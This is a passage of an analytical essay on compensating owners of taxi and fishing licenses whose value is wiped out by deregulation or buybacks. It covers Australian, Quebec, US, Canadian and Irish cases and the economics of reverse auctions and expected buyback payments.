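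Because the payment was flat, whether an owner gained or lost depended on when she had bought. Someone who paid A$367,000 in 2014 was still A$197,000 short after both payments. Startup Daily reports that plates sold for around A$70,000 between the legalization of ride-hailing and the pandemic, so someone who bought then would have made A$80,000. A buyer at the 2022 price would have made A$120,000, unless the eligibility rules or the ban on transfers made for gain prevented it.

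The transport minister, David Elliott, said he wanted to ensure families were not left with debt through no fault of their own. A flat payment is poorly suited to that aim. An owner who still owed A$300,000 on a plate would have been left with half the debt, while one who had inherited a plate and owed nothing received the same amount. Limiting payments to six Sydney plates per owner reduced payments to large fleets. An owner of ten plates received A$900,000, or about 25% of the plates' combined 2014 value.

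The state could have paid much less by offering the market price of A$30,000. But that price was low largely because the state had allowed Uber to operate, and it probably would have been even lower if buyers had not hoped for compensation. The larger payment makes more sense as late compensation for legalizing ride-hailing than as payment for what the state canceled in 2023.

### South Australia's cutoff date

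South Australia acted later than its neighbors and wrote stricter rules. It began canceling permanent taxi licenses in metropolitan Adelaide on December 8, 2025, and set April 30, 2026 as the final date. Every holder gets A$10,000 per license, and some get another A$190,000 for their first one. To qualify for the extra A$190,000, a holder must normally have obtained the license before April 12, 2016, when ride-hailing arrived in the state, and still have held it on December 4, 2025. The South Australian government's *Metropolitan taxi licence cancellation payments* sets out these rules.

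The table compares what an owner who meets every condition would receive in the two cities.

| Licenses owned | Sydney | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$150,000 | A$200,000 |
| 2 | A$300,000 | A$210,000 |
| 6 | A$900,000 | A$250,000 |
| 10 | A$900,000 | A$290,000 |

Adelaide's scheme is more generous to a driver with one license and much less generous to an investor. Its 2016 cutoff also keeps most of the money from people who bought cheaply once the threat was obvious, which follows Michelman's reasoning about buyers who have had plenty of warning. The cutoff has exceptions for certain transfers, such as those within a family or under a divorce settlement.

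The rule that only current license holders are compensated is harder to defend. Someone who bought in 2014 and sold at a heavy loss in 2020 gets nothing, even though she relied on the old rules as much as a neighbor who kept his license and receives A$200,000. Paying former owners would require records of what they paid and what they sold for. It would also reward people who sold early, although they did lose money.

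South Australia also avoids borrowing to make the larger payments. It pays owners over several years, as money comes in from its trip levy and from part of a fee at Adelaide Airport. It pays terminally ill owners first, then the rest in order of plate number, from lowest to highest. The state raises the amounts each year, but an owner with a high plate number and a bank loan may still be in financial trouble before her turn comes. The review behind the scheme recommended raising the levy from A$1 to A$2, according to *Landmark review recommends sweeping reforms* on South Australian politician Tom Koutsantonis' website.

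New South Wales' A$905 million package was more than twice the size of Victoria's and more than nine times the size of Queensland's, according to transport department data cited in *The most generous taxi assistance package in the country*, an announcement by a governing party, the NSW Nationals. The states had different numbers of taxis, so these totals do not show which owners did better. Victoria also had a separate hardship fund, and the ATO notes that some states means-tested their income support.

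### The money from Uber

Taxi owners and drivers also got money from Uber, which had taken their customers. In 2019 the law firm Maurice Blackburn brought a class action alleging that Uber had conspired to operate illegally between 2014 and 2017, intending to harm the taxi and hire car industry. Uber denied this but settled for A$271.8 million in March 2024, the evening before the trial, without admitting liability.

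When the Supreme Court of Victoria approved the settlement that December, A$38.7 million went to the lawyers and A$81.5 million to the fund that had financed the case. That left A$152 million, about 56% of the money, for the industry. According to Startup Daily's *Nearly 9000 taxi drivers just scored $152 million from Uber as compensation* (2024), this came to a little over A$17,000 for each of 8,701 registered members, before distribution costs. Another 6,476 people applied to join late, and the court admitted only 140 of them.

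The settlement covered drivers and operators who had lost income, including those without plates, whom the state schemes for license holders left out. On average, it paid each person about a ninth of what New South Wales paid for one Sydney plate.

The Uber case is also a weak precedent for claims against robotaxi companies, because it depended on the allegation that Uber had broken the law and covered the years before and around legalization. Taxi owners have no similar complaint against a company that waits for its permits, as Waymo has in California, even if it takes just as many of their passengers.

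Claims against governments did worse, and Australian owners got their money from the states through politics rather than the courts. SBS's *Uber to pay Australian taxi operators $272 million* reported that Michael Donelly, a lawyer for the taxi industry, said cases against governments in Victoria, Queensland and Western Australia had failed. He did not give the courts' reasons. State governments start from a strong legal position, because the Australian constitution requires the federal parliament, but not the states, to provide "just terms" when it acquires property. A state parliament can also pass a law saying the state owes nothing, as New South Wales did.

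### What happened to taxis afterwards

The new system took full effect in New South Wales on August 1, 2023. Anyone who meets the requirements can now get a taxi license for A$200 a year, with no limit on the number of licenses and no restriction on where the taxi can operate. If the old cap had still been limiting supply, the number of taxis should have risen.

New South Wales had 6,675 taxi licenses in February 2022 and 6,677 in January 2025, according to IPART. By June 2025 there were 6,109, according to the Point to Point Transport Commissioner's *Taxi Licences*. The likely reason the number did not grow is that competition from ride-hailing had already removed most of the license rent. At a 5% return, a plate worth A$30,000 earned about A$1,500 a year, so abolishing plates gave few people a new reason to drive a taxi.

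Wheelchair users have fared worst. Licenses for wheelchair-accessible taxis fell 35% over the same period, from 1,032 to 672. Some accessible taxis run on standard licenses, so the true decline may be smaller, but IPART heard of people waiting more than two hours for a booked taxi and of bookings that no driver fulfilled. According to the NSW Taxi Council, a state parliamentary committee also found that taxi numbers were continuing to fall, linked this to the legalization of ride-hailing, and said the decline had made taxis harder to get in rural and regional areas.

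Most other passengers can find a taxi quickly. In IPART's 2024 survey, 53% of those who went to a taxi rank waited less than five minutes, as did 34% of those who hailed a taxi in the street. The median fare that passengers reported fell by 4% to 6% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, for both taxis and ride-hailing, according to IPART (2026). The reform abolished only taxi plates, so something else probably caused the drop. Over the same year, taxi use declined while ride-hail use stayed about level.

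No audit or study appears to separate the effects of the buyout from those of ride-hailing and the pandemic. The 2022 Act required the minister to review the new licensing rules after two years and report to parliament within another year. The NSW Government's *Complete a survey*, which requests public comments, lists the aims as more choice for customers, a supply of licenses that follows demand, and cheaper fares. Checking whether these aims were met would test deregulation, but it would not show whether A$905 million was a reasonable price for it or whether the state could have opened the market just as well for less.

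## Quebec taxi permits and the dispute over property

Quebec abolished its taxi permits in 2019 and has paid their holders about C$873 million. The holders sued for the rest of their losses. They could do so because Quebec, unlike New South Wales, never passed a law denying that it owed compensation. They won at trial in 2024 but lost in March 2026, when the Court of Appeal held that the permits were not property the state could expropriate.

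### From a closed market to abolition

From 1973, anyone who ran a taxi in Quebec needed an owner's permit, and the government fixed the number of permits in each area. Holders could sell, lease or mortgage a permit, or leave it to their children. The holders' lawyers, Trudel Johnston & Lespérance, describe this market in their application to the Supreme Court of Canada, *Demande d'autorisation d'appel* (2026). It is one side's account, but much of it relies on the trial judge's findings. About 27% of owners leased out their permits without driving, and another 20% leased them out and drove as well. Most holders were first-generation immigrants, and many were counting on the permit for their retirement.

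The province also encouraged lenders to accept permits as security. A 2001 law, passed partly to reassure lenders such as the financial cooperative Desjardins, confirmed that holders could transfer or pledge any permit issued before November 15, 2000. The reliance argument is therefore stronger for Quebec's permits than for a license whose resale a government merely tolerated.

Just before Uber arrived in October 2014, the average permit was worth C$160,861, and some were worth up to C$200,000. All the permits together were worth C$1.21 billion, which implies there were about 7,500. Uber operated illegally for two years. In September 2016 the government legalized it through a pilot project that exempted its drivers from the taxi rules, and renewed the project every year. In October 2019 the legislature banned further sales of the permits, and a year later they ceased to exist.

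### What the holders received

In September 2017 the responsible minister valued the industry at C$1.2 billion and accepted that the government should compensate holders for the lost value. The first C$250 million followed in March 2018 and covered part of the fall in market prices. After abolishing the permits, the government based further payments on what each holder had originally paid for them, with no adjustment for inflation.

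Total compensation had passed C$873 million by March 2026, according to the law firm Langlois's *Taxi-owner permits* (2026). That is about C$116,000 a permit, or 72% of the permit's value before Uber. The owner of a Sydney taxi plate got at most 46% of the 2014 price.

The average hides large differences between holders, because a refund of the purchase price gives long-time owners little. The holders call this plainly unfair and say it hurt older owners most. They also say that the government's own expert and the trial judge both recognized the problem. The government's method is easier to defend than they acknowledge, because someone who bought in 1985 had collected license rent for more than 30 years.

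### The trial judgment

Dama Metellus, a taxi owner and driver, filed the class action in September 2016, the month the pilot project began. He relied on article 952 of Quebec's Civil Code, which lets the state force an owner to give up property only for a public purpose and with just compensation paid beforehand. Quebec courts also apply the article to disguised expropriation, their term for a regulatory taking, which requires the owner to have lost every reasonable use of the property. Most earlier cases involved zoning, such as a town forbidding all building on someone's land.

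On June 21, 2024, Justice Silvana Conte of the Superior Court ruled that the 2019 law had dispossessed permit holders of a capital asset. She ordered the province to pay C$143,873,463 on top of what it had already paid, plus interest, but refused punitive damages. The award would have brought total compensation to about 84% of what the permits were worth before Uber. *Metellus v. Attorney General of Quebec*, a web page for class members from their lawyers, Trudel Johnston & Lespérance, puts the award at more than C$219 million. The difference is probably interest, since simple interest of just under 7% a year from September 2016 would account for it.

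The size of the award depended on the valuation date. Canadian courts generally ignore a fall in price that the expropriation caused. Conte treated the pilot project as the first step of the expropriation and valued the permits as of September 2016. The holders wanted the 2014 value, which would have meant C$309 million instead of C$144 million. Much of the C$165 million difference was value the permits lost while Uber was operating illegally, though Conte also deducted the value of equipment.

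### Was the permit property?

On March 25, 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed her decision (2026 QCCA 395). Its first reason was that a permit did not give its holder a property right. The court held that because the state regulated permits so heavily, they lacked the usual attributes of ownership and were closer to an important privilege.

The holders reply that nobody disputed at trial that the permits were property. In 2007 the same Court of Appeal had described a taxi permit as more than a simple privilege like a driver's license, and had accepted that a lender could seize one. Patents, company shares and farm quotas are also created by law, and the court did not say how much regulation stops something from being property. The holders also say the court was wrong to write that permits lasted no more than five years, because that was true only of a later kind of permit that is not part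 of the case.

These are serious objections, but an asset can be property in one area of law and not in another. In *Saulnier* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada treated a fishing license as property in bankruptcy law, so creditors could reach its value. This did not mean the government would have to pay if it ended the license. A bank that lends against a permit needs to know whether it can take the permit from the borrower. The 2007 case did not settle the separate question of whether the borrower can make the state keep the permit valuable.

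### Did any reasonable use remain?

The court's second reason was that, even if the permits were property, the holders had not lost every reasonable use of them. They could still run a taxi business and keep the profits. They had lost a monopoly, and the court accepted the government's argument that Metellus was really complaining about the permits' lower value.

The holders answer that before 2019 they could sell, lease, mortgage or bequeath a place in a protected market. Afterwards they could drive a taxi on the same terms as people who had never owned a permit.

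On this point the holders have the better argument. If everyone may now do what only permit holders could before, the remaining right to drive doesn't come from the permit. A landowner whose field becomes a public footpath can still walk across it, but few people would call that a remaining use of his property. The 27% of owners who leased out their permits and did not drive also lost the only use they made of them. The court's reasoning fits the pilot project better, because the permits still existed then and had only lost some of their value.

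### Did the state gain anything?

The third reason was that the government had acquired nothing when it abolished the permits. This requirement comes from the common law, the judge-made law of Canada's other provinces. There, an owner who claims that a regulation amounts to a taking must show two things:

- The regulation removed all reasonable uses of the property.
- The public authority acquired the property or some advantage flowing from it.

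The Supreme Court of Canada restated this test in *Annapolis* (2022), a five-to-four decision. A developer said that Halifax had refused to let it build on its land while encouraging people to use the land as a park, and the court allowed the claim to go to trial. In its *Comments on Annapolis Group Inc. v Halifax Regional Municipality, 2022 SCC 36* (2022), the law firm Fasken welcomed the decision as a step forward for owners and expected it to have a major influence in Quebec. The decision did have an influence there, but in *Metellus* it helped the government.

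The permit holders argued that all nine judges in *Annapolis* had said that Quebec law does not require an acquisition by the state. The Court of Appeal agreed that Quebec does not use the same two-part test. But it noted that article 952 refers to a transfer of ownership, and concluded that the government or the public must still gain something. Langlois explains that courts presume this gain when the property is land, but that the claimant has to prove it for other property, including permits.

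The holders object that this makes compensation almost impossible for property that exists only in law, because a permit disappears when the government abolishes it, while a truck the government takes still exists. They also say that the province did gain, because charges introduced with the pilot project and the 2019 law have brought in hundreds of millions of dollars. But if the charges work as a transition levy and only cover the cost of compensation, the province has made no profit from abolition.

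The holders may have a better argument in Langlois' reading, under which the gain can go to the community instead of the government. When a town turns expropriated land into a park, its residents benefit. Passengers also benefit when their fares no longer include the license rent that used to go to permit holders. The court answered that a state which ends a monopoly without taking over its substance or its profits "does not expropriate. It governs." It worried that the opposite rule would make it hard for governments to modernize old laws. Still, a park and a lower fare both benefit the public at an owner's expense, and it is hard to see why only the park should count.

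### The fish exporter that won

*Manitoba Fisheries* (1978) is the clearest Canadian case of a government acquiring property in this way. The federal government had given a new public corporation the sole right to export freshwater fish from Manitoba and several other places. A private exporter kept its buildings and equipment but lost its customers, who had to buy from the corporation. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the company's goodwill, meaning the value of its established trade, was property and that the government had in effect taken it. Because the law did not rule out compensation, the company was entitled to the value of its business as a going concern, minus the value of its remaining assets.

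The holders in *Metellus* rely on the Manitoba case because the government there gained only the commercial advantage of a monopoly, not the company. They conclude that the state's gain need not match the owner's loss. But in Manitoba the state closed a market and took over the trade, whereas Quebec opened its market and the passengers went to Uber and other drivers. That difference favors Quebec even if one rejects the Court of Appeal's other two reasons.

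### The clause that Quebec withdrew

Canadian legislatures can refuse compensation if they say so clearly. The day before the 2019 law passed, the minister proposed an amendment to bar claims like this one, then withdrew it. The holders argue that the court gave the government a protection the legislature had decided not to adopt.

The minister may have withdrawn the amendment because he or she thought a court should hear the holders' claim, or thought they had no valid claim to block. But the episode suggests that refusing to pay hurts a government politically, and that a government would rather avoid this harm by leaving the matter to judges if it can.

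The holders applied for leave to appeal on May 25, 2026, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket, *Dama Metellus v. Attorney General of Quebec* (2026). In late September Trudel Johnston & Lespérance still listed the application as undecided. Even if the court agrees to hear the case, a final ruling will come more than ten years after Metellus first sued, and some holders who planned to retire on their permits will have died by then.

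### Chicago and the right to exclude competitors

American courts have reached much the same result as the Quebec Court of Appeal with a shorter argument. They asked what a taxi medallion entitles its owner to do.

In *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago* (2016), taxi companies complained that Chicago had let Uber and similar services operate under lighter rules. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a medallion gives its owner a right to operate a taxi but not a right to keep competitors out. He compared it to a coffee shop license, which doesn't let the owner stop a tea shop from opening. He warned that economic progress might stop if established businesses had a constitutional right to exclude new ones.

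Posner did say the companies would have had a better claim if the city had confiscated their medallions. That reasoning could support compensation when a government bars license holders from working, but probably not when it drops the license requirement and lets anyone do the work. On the same day, his court rejected a claim against Milwaukee, which had lifted its cap on taxi permits. Another federal appeals court had reached the same conclusion about Minneapolis in 2009.

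Posner's comparison is flawed because no city auctions coffee shop licenses while promising to limit the number of shops. Posner would reply that a buyer can pay for an expectation without acquiring a right. That is legally sound, but it doesn't answer the moral argument from reliance.

### Ottawa and the failure to enforce

Taxi owners in Ottawa argued instead that the city had been negligent in failing to enforce its taxi by-law against Uber, which arrived there in 2014. In May 2024, in *Metro Taxi Ltd. v. City of Ottawa*, Justice Marc Smith of Ontario's Superior Court agreed that the city had been negligent from Uber's arrival until September 2016, when new rules made Uber's service legal. He left the amount of damages for later.

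This approach avoids the dispute over property, because the owners only had to show that the city owed them reasonable care in enforcing the rules and that its failure cost them money. But it covers only the short period before the competition becomes lawful, because Canadian courts rarely hold governments liable for genuine policy decisions such as legalizing a competitor. In Quebec, the equivalent loss is the fall in permit prices between October 2014 and September 2016, which Conte's valuation date left out. An Ottawa-style claim therefore targets the loss that expropriation law is least likely to cover. However, an Ontario trial judgment doesn't bind courts in other provinces, and after reading it, few cities would do so little to stop an illegal service.

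### Ireland's hardship payments

Ireland opened its taxi market faster than any of these places and paid much less compensation. In October 2000 the High Court ruled that the government had no legal power to restrict taxi numbers as it had been doing. The next month the responsible minister made licenses available to every qualified applicant. Dublin licenses, which had been selling for roughly IR£80,000 (about €100,000), lost their scarcity value almost at once.

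License holders had little chance in court. In *Hempenstall*, a case from the early 1990s, an Irish judge had already held that a license created by law comes with an implied condition that the law may change. The government refused to compensate holders for the lost value. It later set up a hardship panel, which recommended payments of €3,000 to €15,000 to people in particular financial difficulty. The largest payment was about 15% of what a Dublin license had cost.

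Ireland's approach cost the public far less than Quebec's and directed the money to people in need. But a driver who had borrowed €100,000 the year before could receive at most €15,000, and many received nothing. Ireland could act so abruptly partly because a court had struck down the cap, so the government had less reason to bargain with the holders first.

### A license that AI makes worthless

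None of these courts considered AI, so the table is an inference from their reasoning. For each of the three ways AI can remove a license's value, it shows whether the state would have to pay if no law settled the matter.

| Reasoning | State abolishes the license | State admits AI competitors | Customers switch to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec trial judge | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Quebec Court of Appeal | Only if the license is property and the state gains | No | No |
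| *Manitoba Fisheries* | Only if the state takes over the trade | No | No |
| Chicago | Only if holders may no longer work | No | No |
| Ottawa | No | Only for a period of illegal competition | No |

A holder whose license is still in force would probably lose under every approach if customers preferred an AI service, because the state would have taken nothing. The holder's claim would be only slightly better if the state let AI competitors into the market. Conte counted the pilot project as the start of an expropriation because abolition followed three years later. Without the abolition, she might have seen the project as ordinary regulation.

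The answer could change if a city gave its own robotaxi fleet the sole right to carry passengers. Taxi owners would then be in nearly the same position as the Manitoba fish exporter, because the city would have taken over their trade. A city that licenses Waymo, even on generous terms, does not acquire that trade.

Lawyers might find the Ottawa approach awkward to use if chatbots give legal advice that the law reserves to lawyers and nobody enforces the rule. In much of Canada, the lawyers' own professional regulator is responsible for enforcing it, so they would have to sue an institution run largely by lawyers.

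The valuation date could matter even where the state abolishes the license. Suppose robotaxis reduce a license's value from $400,000 to $133,333 over several years, and the state then cancels it. The holder could claim $400,000 if a court treats the first robotaxi permit as the beginning of the expropriation, as Conte treated the pilot project, but only $133,333 if the court attributes the earlier decline to lawful competition.

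## Fishing license buybacks and the effect of expecting them

A government that buys licenses at auction doesn't need a court or an assessor to value them, because the holders name their own prices. Governments have often bought fishing permits this way, sometimes several times in the same fishery, so fisheries are a good place to see what happens when license holders come to expect payment.

The main reason to buy back fishing permits is that too many boats chase the same fish. Nobody owns a fish until someone catches it, so each boat owner has a reason to buy a faster boat or a bigger net to catch fish before others do. If 60 boats could land the whole permitted catch and 100 are fishing, the other 40 burn fuel and pay crews without adding to the catch. Buying out 40 boats raises the remaining owners' profits and may help the fish stock recover. Governments have also used buybacks to give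 disaster aid and to compensate fishers for closed areas (Holland, Steiner and Warlick, *Can vessel buybacks pay off*, 2017).

### How a reverse auction works

In a reverse auction, sellers compete by asking for less, and the buyer accepts the cheapest offers until the money runs out. The buyer must first decide how to compare offers. For a buyback of West Coast trawlers, the US fishing regulator divided each owner's asking price by the yearly value of the boat's past catch (National Marine Fisheries Service, *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions*, 2003).

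Suppose a fund has $700,000 and receives five bids.

| Owner | Asking price | Yearly catch | Price divided by catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300,000 | $500,000 | 0.6 |
| B | $350,000 | $500,000 | 0.7 |
| C | $200,000 | $200,000 | 1.0 |
| D | $240,000 | $120,000 | 2.0 |
| E | $100,000 | $10,000 | 10.0 |

The fund accepts A and B for $650,000, then stops because adding C would exceed its budget. It has removed two boats that together caught $1 million of fish a year, at a cost of 65 cents per dollar of yearly catch.

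If the fund took the lowest asking prices, it would buy out E, C and D for $540,000. That is one more license, but those three boats caught only $330,000 of fish a year, so the fund would pay $1.64 for each dollar of annual catch it removed. E hardly fishes, so buying it out for $100,000 would barely reduce the total catch.

Sellers receive what they asked for, so they have a reason to ask for more than the lowest price they would accept. B could have asked for $400,000 and still won, but would have lost at $410,000. Since B can't see the other bids, asking for more risks losing the sale, which keeps prices down.

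### The trawler buyback that the remaining fleet repays

In 2000 the US government declared the West Coast groundfish industry a failure. Catches had fallen to less than half their earlier average of about 74,000 tons a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Use Buyout Offer to Reel in West Coast Fishermen*. Congress approved a buyback of up to $46 million in 2003. Taxpayers paid $10 million, and the government lent the industry the rest as a 30-year loan.

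Sellers had to give up all federal fishing permits tied to the boat, along with its state permits for crab and shrimp, and the boat could never fish again anywhere. They could keep most boats for other work, but had to scrap any registered only with a state.

The regulator then asked permit holders to vote on a fee of up to 5% of the value of their landings to repay the loan. Over 85% approved. That figure may overstate support among people who would have to pay, because bidders could also vote and did not yet know whether they had won. The program bought out 91 boats and 239 permits for $45,662,471, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*. That is about $502,000 a boat.

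The trawl fleet's share of the loan, $28.4 million at 6.97% interest, had grown to more than $32.5 million by 2011. Interest began in March 2004, but the regulator had no system for collecting payments until September 2005, according to Saving Seafood (2020), an industry news site. By the start of 2020, West Coast fishermen had paid more than $38 million and still owed nearly $20 million, according to the Monterey Bay Fisheries Trust's *West Coast fishermen score a big win with federal buyback loan relief*. That August the government cut the debt by $5.9 million to make up for its delay in setting up collection. The trawl fleet's fee has been 2.25% since January 2025.

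Whether the buyback was worth what the fleet paid depends on what the fleet gained. In 2011 the regulator gave each remaining permit owner a tradable share of the yearly catch, based on past landings. These owners also divided up the shares that the departed boats would have received. Holland and colleagues estimated the yearly value of these additional shares from the prices at which owners sold one-year fishing rights. The table gives yearly averages for 2011–14.

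| Catch | Value of extra shares | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific whiting | $0.57 million | $1.87 million |
| Other groundfish | $3.51 million | $1.44 million |
| Total | $4.08 million | $3.31 million |

By this measure, the fleet as a whole had a net gain. The result was less clear when they counted profits after all the boats' costs, including maintenance and equipment. The extra shares then brought in $2.37 million a year, less than the fees, though the fees were also paying the loan off early. They did not estimate what profits would have been without the buyback.

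The buyback's gains and costs fell on different people. The boats that left had caught only about 6% of the whiting but over 40% of some other valuable species, yet all trawl boats paid the same percentage fee. Newcomers who received none of the extra shares also paid it, but owners who sold their yearly fishing rights to someone else paid nothing directly. Holland and colleagues suggested charging the owners of the shares instead.

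### Australia's secret budgets

Australia's Securing our Fishing Future package was larger and used public money. The government announced it in November 2005 as a one-off package of A$220 million, including up to A$149 million to buy fishing rights. Owners made 875 offers in two rounds during 2006, and the government accepted 292 of them for A$148.7 million, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Buyback Component of the Securing our Fishing Future* (2009). The government bought more than 550 fishing rights, about a third of those available. Successful offers ranged from A$6,000 to A$9.6 million.

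Many owners offered rights in several fisheries as a package, so government economists used a computer program to find the best combination of offers. Outside experts had advised the fisheries department to judge offers by how much fishing they would remove for the money. The department instead defined value for money as the largest number of rights it could buy within its budgets and targets. That approach is closer to buying out E, C and D than to buying out A and B, especially because unused rights were eligible.

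The department exceeded its targets in three of the four main fisheries but bought only 22 of the 122 scallop licenses it wanted in Bass Strait. In the first round, it was willing to pay an average of A$39,000 per license. Owners asked for an average of A$285,566, and none asked for less than A$85,000, even though the government had closed the fishery for at least three years.

Officials had helped create this gap by not telling the scallop owners the budget or the target. They also suggested at information sessions that an owner who had to sell a boat at half its value might add the loss to the asking price. An auction works poorly when sellers expect the buyer to cover their losses and the buyer wants a low price.

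Skippers who lost their jobs because of a sale could claim A$5,000, and other crew could claim A$3,000. In total, 99 people received A$375,000, about a quarter of one percent of what the government paid the owners.

The early financial results were good for those who stayed. FiskerForum's *Commonwealth fisheries on up front* (2010) reported that government economists had found improved profitability in three of the fisheries. But other things had changed too, and the fisheries regulator noted that the catch per boat in the tuna fishery had probably risen mainly because of a growing albacore fishery.

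### Queensland's gillnet ban

Both of those programs let owners refuse. In Queensland, owners could not keep their old business by refusing, because the state was banning their equipment. On June 5, 2023, the Australian and Queensland governments announced more than A$160 million to phase out gillnets in the Great Barrier Reef, where they also trap turtles and dugongs, and to deal with other high-risk fishing. The ban takes full effect in mid-2027.

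The state offered license holders market value plus three years of payments in place of income, according to AAP's *Gillnet fishing ban to protect Great Barrier Reef*. It also bought and destroyed the nets. QRIDA's *Fisheries Structural Adjustment Scheme* (2024) set the price for the nets at A$12.50 a meter, so a fisher with 4.5 kilometers of usable net received A$56,250.

Paying for both the license and lost income may count license rent twice, since the price of a license already reflects future rent. But a fisher's income also includes pay for work and a return on the boat. By paying for both, Queensland covered some of the losses that New South Wales left out when it paid taxi owners only for their plates.

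The industry still objected to the price. David Bobberman of the Queensland Seafood Industry Association said that licenses had sold for A$100,000 to A$120,000 within the previous year, well above the state's figure, according to the North Queensland Register's *We will fight this*. With a reverse auction, the state would have avoided that argument but might not have bought every license. In an earlier round, Queensland wanted 46 net licenses and bought 27, for A$3.31 million, FiskerForum reported.

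The payments have not ended the dispute. By October 2026, fishers who had already received assistance were asking for another three years, according to *The Fish the Gillnet Ban Won't Save* (Herbivore Club, 2026), an animal advocacy newsletter that cites ABC News. Trials of other equipment had not produced a replacement for the nets.

Another complaint is that buybacks reward people who helped cause the problem. In August 2026, New South Wales announced a plan to buy back abalone licenses. Aboriginal fishers called it a golden handshake for the commercial divers they hold largely responsible for the decline in abalone, according to *Cultural fishers slam plan to buy back abalone licences* (2026) in the Koori Mail.

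### How fishing capacity comes back

Buying permits reduces fishing only if other people don't fish more to make up the difference. Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999), in *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work*, surveyed programs around the world and found that their designs varied widely and had important effects on the results. Good design helped, but they saw limits to what it could achieve.

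The owners keenest to sell are often those who fish least. An idle permit earns nothing, so its owner will accept almost any price. *Fisheries Buybacks*, a 2007 collection edited by Curtis and Squires, describes how a government's expectations about who will sell can be self-fulfilling. If it expects only the owners of unproductive boats to sell, it offers a low price, which only those owners accept. Raising the offer, or letting owners bid, can fix this.

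A different problem arises when idle permits stay in circulation, because their owners can start fishing after a buyback. *Commercial Fisheries*, a June 2000 report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes this happening in New England. Owners of 62 previously inactive boats began fishing after a buyback there and replaced as much as two thirds of the capacity that the government had bought, so the lasting reduction could have been as little as a third of what it paid for.

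Sellers can also put the money back into fishing. GAO found that nine of the New England sellers had become mainly lobster fishermen. On the West Coast, a commenter on the 2003 rules warned that sellers might use their payments to buy crab or shrimp permits and lease them to boats already in those fisheries. The regulator replied that it had no legal power to stop them. Oregon's shrimp rules would have undone part of a large buyback, because they required the state to hold a lottery for new permits whenever the number of active permits fell below 150.

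The remaining owners may also invest in better engines or larger nets, which pay for themselves sooner when there are fewer rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* calls this investment "capital stuffing".

### Investing because of the next buyback

In all of these cases, capacity returns after the government has paid. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) argued in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* that the damage can begin earlier, because boat owners who expect a buyback invest more before it happens.

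The argument starts with the decision to buy a boat. Someone will buy one as long as the profits from fishing, valued in today's money, at least cover its cost. Each new boat leaves less fish for the others, so profits per boat fall until the next buyer would only break even. At that point people stop buying boats. An expected buyback adds to what a boat will bring in, so the fleet keeps growing until

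cost of a boat = value today of fishing profits + value today of the expected payment

Suppose a boat costs $400,000 and has no other use. The fishery will be profitable for ten years, and then fish will be so scarce that boats will only cover their running costs. At a 5% rate of return, a boat has to earn about $51,800 a year for ten years to repay its cost. If the fishery's total profit is $5.18 million a year, it will attract 100 boats.

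Suppose everyone expects the government to pay $200,000 for each boat at the end of the ten years. That payment is worth about $122,800 today, so fishing only has to cover the other $277,200. Boats then break even on about $35,900 a year, and the same fishery attracts 144 of them. If owners expect only a 50% chance of being paid, it attracts 118.

The 44 additional boats cost $17.6 million and add nothing to total profit. They also raise the cost of the buyback from $20 million for 100 boats to $28.8 million for 144. The owners don't benefit, since each still only breaks even. As in Tullock's transitional gains trap, competition to enter uses up the value of the payment. The example understates the harm in one respect, because it keeps total profit fixed. In a real fishery, 144 boats could exhaust the fish sooner than 100 would.

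The effect depends on boats losing most of their value outside the fishery. If owners could resell their boats at close to full price, they would sell when profits fell, and the government would have little reason to buy them out.

A government can't easily solve this by announcing that it will never pay. Ruling out a buyback is the best policy before people buy boats, but once there are too many boats, the best policy may be to pay some owners to leave. Owners can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt the announcement. Economists call this a time consistency problem. Clark, Munro and colleagues concluded in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* (2007) that giving fishers individual catch quotas would not fully remove it. Owners who expect such quotas may still invest too much before the quotas take effect.

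### Do owners really expect to be paid?

Some license holders have good reason to expect buybacks. The Australian government bought out fishing rights in the South East Trawl Fishery four times in 31 years. The first two buybacks were in 1992 and 1998, and the third was part of a "one-off" package in 2005–06. In May 2023 the government provided up to A$20 million and bought another 21 boat rights, according to the Department of Agriculture's *South East Trawl Fishery structural adjustment package*.

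The government had new reasons for a buyout in 2023. Several fish species were not recovering, and ICSF's *Australian authorities to buy out fisheries citing climate crisis* reports that the fisheries regulator cited climate change as a reason for a buyout for the first time. The ministers of 2005 may have been sincere in calling their offer the only one, but a boat owner could believe them and still expect a later government to face a new crisis and pay again.

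In October 2013, Queensland was already in the third phase of a A$9 million buyback of net fishing licenses and had just widened the rules so that more people could sell, according to Newsport's *Net buyback opened up to more fishers* (2013). Anyone who refused the first offer therefore had some reason to think a better one might follow, as it did for taxi owners in Sydney.

This shows that expecting a payment was reasonable, but not that people acted on that expectation. *Fisheries Buybacks* gives more direct evidence from Norway, where boat owners had drawn up a plan to pay for a buyback themselves but dropped it when they learned that the government was willing to use public money. The prospect of a payment changed who would pay for the buyback, but the case doesn't show whether it affected how many boats people bought.

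The return of fishing capacity after buybacks is well documented, but it is limited evidence that expecting buybacks encourages investment. The New England owners who started fishing again could have done so because there were fewer competitors, even if they were certain there would be no more buybacks. A proper test would compare investment in similar fisheries where owners had different expectations, but expectations are hard to observe. The direction of the effect is convincing because it depends only on people counting an expected payment as income, but the size of the effect is unknown.

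### Rules that reduce the problem

A cut-off date stops people from joining a fishery to collect the payment. The US regulator scored bids on catches from 1998 to 2001, a period that ended two years before it invited the bids, so nobody could raise a score by catching more fish at the last minute. In 2003 it also announced that catches after that year would not count toward any future quotas, eight years before it handed out quotas. But a cut-off protects only the current program, since someone who buys a boat just after the date may be hoping to qualify for the next program.

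A promise to pay only once would stop owners from counting on later buybacks if they believed it. The Australian record suggests that they shouldn't, at least when the promise comes from ministers whose successors can break it. It may work better to fund the buyback with a loan that the remaining owners repay, because an owner who expects a buyback must then allow for the chance of being one of those repaying it. The vote also lets owners reject a price they think is too high.

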